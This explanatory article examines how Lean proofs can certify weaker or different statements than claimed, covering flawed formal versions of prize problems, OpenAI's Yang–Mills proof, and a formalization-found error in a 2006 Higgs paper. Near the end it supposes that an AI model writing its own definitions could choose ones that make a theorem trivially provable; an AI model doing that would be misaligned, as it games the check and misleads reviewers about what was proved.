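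The kernel does not check whether an axiom is true, but the command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem relies on and reveals any `sorry`. Most formal mathematics uses three standard axioms. One treats equivalent statements as equal, another selects an element from any non-empty type, and the third lets mathematicians treat objects as equal when they have declared them to be related. Any other entry in the list needs a justification. If two added axioms contradict each other, every statement becomes provable, including false ones.

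Proof assistants have no command that checks whether a definition means what its name suggests or whether a theorem is as strong as announced. A machine-checked proof can therefore establish a different or weaker statement than the one claimed, which is the formal counterpart of question substitution.

### An illustration: existence without a theory

The following example is an invented illustration. It "proves" that a gauge theory with a mass gap exists for every gauge group:

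```lean
structure GaugeTheory (G : Type) where
  vacuumEnergy : ℝ
  nextEnergy : ℝ
  vacuum_is_zero : vacuumEnergy = 0
  mass_gap : vacuumEnergy < nextEnergy

theorem existence_and_mass_gap (G : Type) :
    Nonempty (GaugeTheory G) :=
  ⟨⟨0, 1, rfl, by norm_num⟩⟩
```

In the definition, a gauge theory consists of two energies, the lower of which is zero. The theorem is that at least one such theory exists for every $G$, and the last line proves this by supplying the numbers 0 and 1. $G$ doesn't have to be a group. The proof contains no `sorry` and no extra axiom, but it does not involve fields, spacetime or any other physics.

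A more realistic definition can have the same defect. Suppose it required a quantum field theory in four-dimensional spacetime that satisfies all the standard axioms. A free field of mass $m$ would qualify, and it even has a mass gap of $m$, but its particles never interact. Michael Douglas and colleagues had already formalized the free field in Lean, so a theorem asserting only that such a theory exists would add nothing to their work.

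The label "axiom-free" is weak evidence about what a theorem means. In *New Member*, Washburn (2025) asked other Lean users for feedback on 9,250 lines of code that he described as a proof of Yang–Mills existence and the mass gap without axioms or `sorry`. He had reduced the problem to four constants from a framework of his own. The final theorem is that certain objects satisfy a condition called `is_pure_su3_ym`. Even if every line is valid, the theorem's significance depends on how he defined that condition.

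### Faulty statements of famous problems

Experienced authors also write formal statements that don't express what they intended. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* is a public collection of formal statements of the seven prize problems. After a review in September 2026, its maintainers withdrew two of the statements as targets for a proof.

In Yang–Mills theory, one calculates the curvature, which generalizes the electric and magnetic fields, from the connection. The formal version of the Yang–Mills problem stored the two as unrelated data. Its Lie algebra, which should describe the gauge group's infinitesimal transformations, lacked the bracket that records how they fail to commute. The group meant to express relativity could be any group, with no link to the Hamiltonian. A two-dimensional toy model therefore satisfies the existence statement.

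Until the review, this version also contained a contradictory axiom about the vacuum, so no theory could satisfy the definition. Such a mistake makes an existence theorem impossible to prove, but it makes every claim about *all* such theories true, because none exist.

The other withdrawn statement, for the Hodge conjecture in geometry, failed in that way. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard showed that the definition required the points of a geometric shape to correspond one-to-one with a certain set of maps and also to fit inside a projective space. For any shape that has points, the set of maps is too large to fit, so only shapes without points met the definition, and the conjecture held for them trivially. Fixing this defect alone would have made the formal statement false, because the definitions had a second gap.

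The Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, shows how a statement can be too weak even if all its definitions are right. The official problem can be solved by proving any one of four statements, labeled A to D. Roughly, A is the claim that a smooth flow in unbounded space always stays smooth if no force acts on it, and C is the claim that some flow, possibly with a force, breaks down. An obvious way to combine them is a theorem that at least one of the four is true, but this can be proved without any knowledge of fluids. Either A is true or some flow breaks down, which makes C true. The maintainers removed this version in June, found that it had returned in July, and removed it again in September.

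OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof avoids that problem by naming the statements it establishes, C and D. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that GPT-6 Astra formalized and verified the argument in 17 hours, but describes the published claim as narrower than the original announcement. The official wording lets anyone compare the Lean theorem with statement C.

### OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof

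OpenAI announced the Yang–Mills proof on 26 October 2026 and at first showed it to only five physicists, according to Lausson's *OpenAI affirme avoir résolu l'une des plus grandes énigmes de la physique* (2026). The written version is 1,147 pages long.

The company had approached David Gross, who won a Nobel Prize for a discovery about Yang–Mills theory, and he assembled the rest of the committee. According to 4gravitons, the other members were Arthur Jaffe, who co-wrote the official statement of the prize problem and is a leading figure in making such theories mathematically consistent; Michael Douglas, who had followed progress on the problem for twenty years; and Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov, mathematically skilled physicists without a direct connection to the problem.

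The 4gravitons blogger had not expected an AI system to settle this problem soon. The blogger did not doubt that AI could solve hard problems, but thought the field had so many competing assumptions that a solution might convince one person and seem totally unsatisfactory to another. A proof would have to be valid, and people would also have to agree that it proved the right thing.

The committee concentrated on that point. In its second statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, issued on 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and comparing the Lean version with the written one.

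About a week later they published the Lean proof and a favorable assessment. Antipov (2026), in *Нейросеть OpenAI поставила физиков в тупик*, summarizes the findings. The proof constructs the theory on a lattice, a grid of points in spacetime, and then shrinks the grid's spacing to zero. Physicists have long used this approach for simulations. In its standard form, each link between neighboring points carries a matrix from the gauge group, and a configuration has a probability proportional to

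$$\exp\left(\beta\sum_p\operatorname{Re}\operatorname{tr}U_p\right),$$

where $U_p$ is the product of the matrices around a small square $p$, and $\beta$ is larger when the coupling is weaker. In a finite box there are finitely many links, so all predictions are ordinary integrals and the lattice theory certainly exists. The hard part is to show that its predictions settle down to a sensible limit as the spacing shrinks. Earlier attempts had run into serious trouble there.

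### A theorem that was slightly too weak

The committee's fourth statement, of 25 November, added a qualification. Douglas, Gross and colleagues write that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the constructed theory is Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the construction passed. Douglas, Gross and colleagues say that for a problem like this one, a computer can determine whether the formal proof is valid, and the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced."

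OpenAI's models had built the right theory, but the original theorem did not show that it was the right one. In a prose argument, this would be a correct answer given without support. The kernel would also have accepted a wrong theory that satisfied the original theorem.

The fourth statement does not spell out the stronger tests. The official problem gives a good idea of what such tests have to cover, though. Jaffe and Witten ask for quantum fields that correspond to expressions in the curvature $F$ which don't depend on the choice of gauge, such as $\operatorname{tr}F^2$. They also ask that these fields behave at short distances as asymptotic freedom predicts. This is the discovery for which Gross shared the Nobel Prize, that the force weakens as particles approach each other. For the gauge group SU($N$), the coupling $g$ at a very short distance $r$ is approximately

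$$g^2(r)\approx\frac{24\pi^2}{11N\,\log(1/r\Lambda)},$$

where $\Lambda$ is a fixed energy scale.

This requirement excludes theories that satisfy the general axioms but are not Yang–Mills theory. In a theory of free photons, the correlation between $F^2$ at two points is exactly proportional to $r^{-8}$. In Yang–Mills theory, the coupling adds a slowly varying logarithmic correction, whose size depends on the gauge group through the $11N$ in the formula. A theorem that included this behavior would rule out every free field and could even distinguish SU(2) from SU(3), which the general axioms alone cannot do.

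### What the result leaves open

The assessed result covers pure Yang–Mills theory, which contains force carriers but no matter. OpenAI also says its models have proved the existence of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of quarks and gluons. KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* lists both that theory and completions of the Standard Model among the group's subjects. On 25 November, the committee released all the OpenAI material it still held, marked each item as unassessed and listed the problems it already knew of.

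In late November, nobody had yet proved that Yang–Mills theory has a mass gap, though experiments and simulations indicate that it does. In a theory with a mass gap, every state other than the vacuum has at least a fixed amount more energy than the vacuum. The million-dollar prize requires a proof of both the theory's existence and the gap, so it was still unclaimed on 1 December, when *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами* (Antipov, 2026) explained the result.

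The proof also leaves open whether the theory is unique in infinite space, since the theorem shows only that at least one exists. Constructions of this type usually start in a finite box and then enlarge it. If different ways of enlarging the box led to different limits, there would be several infinite-volume theories with the same gauge group.

The committee found that the construction rests on earlier work that OpenAI's material does not properly credit. The fourth statement doesn't name that work. No proof checker could have detected this fault, since a checker such as Lean tracks which lemmas a proof uses but not who had the ideas behind them.

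Antipov reports that the experts used OpenAI's own Astra model to study the code and acknowledged that they had not fully grasped the argument. This matters little for the validity of the proof, since the kernel has checked it. It matters more for the definitions, which a model and the people relying on its explanations could misread in the same way. The committee found the original theorem inadequate and wrote its own tests instead of accepting the one supplied, which is reassuring. Other specialists can now examine the same files.

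### An error in a human paper

Lean has also exposed a mistake that physicists had overlooked for twenty years. The mistake was in *Stability and Symmetry Breaking in the General Two-Higgs-Doublet Model*, a widely cited 2006 paper by Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel about a model with two Higgs fields, $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$, instead of one. The potential $V$ gives the energy for each value of the fields. If $V$ has no lower limit, the model has no lowest-energy state, so physicists want to know which potentials are stable, meaning bounded from below.

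The potential depends on the overall size of the fields, $K_0=\|\Phi_1\|^2+\|\Phi_2\|^2$, and on a vector $\vec k$ of length at most one, which describes their relative size and orientation:

$$V=K_0\,J_2(\vec k)+K_0^2\,J_4(\vec k).$$

Here $J_2$ comes from the mass terms and $J_4$ from the interactions. The 2006 paper claimed that the potential is stable exactly when every $\vec k$ satisfies either $J_4>0$, or $J_4=0$ and $J_2\ge0$. The natural reasoning is that the $J_4$ term dominates for large fields, and if it vanishes, the $J_2$ term determines stability.

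Tooby-Smith shows that every stable potential satisfies this condition, but that some unstable ones do too. The failed step is inferring that $V$ is bounded below over all directions because it is bounded below in each one. If $J_2$ is negative and $J_4$ positive, the lowest value of $V$ for a given $\vec k$ is $-J_2^2/4J_4$, which is finite but may fall without limit as $\vec k$ varies.

His counterexample is

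$$V=2\operatorname{Im}\Phi_1^\dagger\Phi_2+\|\Phi_1-\Phi_2\|^4,$$

for which $J_2=k_2$ and $J_4=(1-k_1)^2$. The interaction part vanishes only at $k_1=1$. Since $\vec k$ has length at most one, $k_2$ is then zero, so $J_2=0$ and the condition holds. But consider the nearby directions $\vec k=(\cos t,-\sin t,0)$. The lowest value of $V$ there is

$$-\frac{\sin^2t}{4(1-\cos t)^2}=-\frac14\cot^2\frac t2 ,$$

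which is about $-100$ at $t=0.1$ and $-10{,}000$ at $t=0.01$. The potential has no lower limit.

A correct condition needs one constant for all directions. Tooby-Smith proves that $V$ is stable exactly when some number $c\ge0$ satisfies, for every $\vec k$,

$$J_4\ge0,\qquad\text{and}\qquad J_2^2\le4c\,J_4\ \text{ wherever } J_2<0 .$$

The original error resembles the compatibility gap in the proofs about smoothing a surface, where the pieces were fine individually but not as a whole. In prose, "every direction has a lower limit" is easy to confuse with "one lower limit works for every direction". The Lean definition of stability introduces the constant before the fields, so a proof has to supply a single constant that works for all field values.

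Tooby-Smith came across the mistake while adding standard results to Physlib, an open library of physics in Lean. He had chosen this paper because its mathematical style made an error seem unlikely. He wrote and checked the statements largely without AI. They are also elementary, since they concern polynomials in four complex numbers, so they are unlikely to mean something other than intended.

The practical damage seems limited, because the error affects only potentials on the boundary between stable and unstable, and many physicists consider only the interaction part, for which the paper's conclusions hold. The paper's online version now cites Tooby-Smith's correction. He believes this is the first non-trivial error in a research-level physics paper found through formalization, and he worries that there are many more, since this was among the first such papers anyone tried to formalize.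 One case can't establish how common such errors are, but he chose this paper because it seemed reliable, so the result doesn't come from a search for weak papers.

### How much physics can Lean check?

Formalization works well for physics that starts from exact definitions. Physlib's contributors choose a starting point, as physicists do in papers, and prove what follows from it rather than trying to derive everything from first principles. The Higgs potential and lattice field theory both suit this approach.

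The project *lgt* has proved in Lean, without `sorry` or added axioms, that lattice Yang–Mills theory has a mass gap at strong coupling. The theorem shows that correlations fall off exponentially with distance when $\beta$ is below a small bound. But in four dimensions, asymptotic freedom requires $\beta$ to grow without limit as the lattice spacing goes to zero. The theorem therefore doesn't address the prize problem, although both could loosely be called "the Yang–Mills mass gap".

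Many arguments in quantum field theory don't have such a starting point. They rely on the path integral or on theories that nobody has constructed. *seiberg-witten* formalizes a famous solution of a supersymmetric relative of Yang–Mills theory, even though the solution has no rigorous proof. It does this by stating the physical inputs as eight named postulates, H0 to H7, along with rules that translate physical quantities into mathematical ones. These are hypotheses of the theorems, not axioms, and Lean checks that the solution follows from them.

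This is a good format for AI-generated derivations because it makes hidden premises visible. A physicist who doubts the conclusion can examine the postulates directly instead of searching through pages of algebra. But the theorem is conditional on those postulates, and Lean can't establish that nature or the intended theory satisfies them. If the postulates contradicted one another, the theorem would be vacuously true and therefore worthless.

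Skeptics argue that formalization misses the physics that matters most. 虎嗅网 reports that deep questions, above all in quantum gravity, have no standard a machine could check, and that some regard the Yang–Mills proof as confirming a conclusion physicists had already assumed. That view fairly describes the proof's effect on everyday calculations but understates its value for mathematics, where the theory's existence had not been proved.

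On the first point the skeptics are largely right for now. Where physicists disagree about what a theory is, a formal statement cannot resolve the disagreement, and a model that writes its own definitions could easily produce ones that make the theorem easy to prove. But this is changing. Yang–Mills theory also lacked an adequate formal statement in the public collection in September 2026, and two months later a committee had tests that it was willing to defend. Formal proofs are also quickly becoming less work to write, as the 17-hour Navier–Stokes formalization shows. Writing the definitions will probably remain slower. The prize-problem collection's maintainers welcome replacements for their two withdrawn statements, but warn that these are "substantial projects, not patches."
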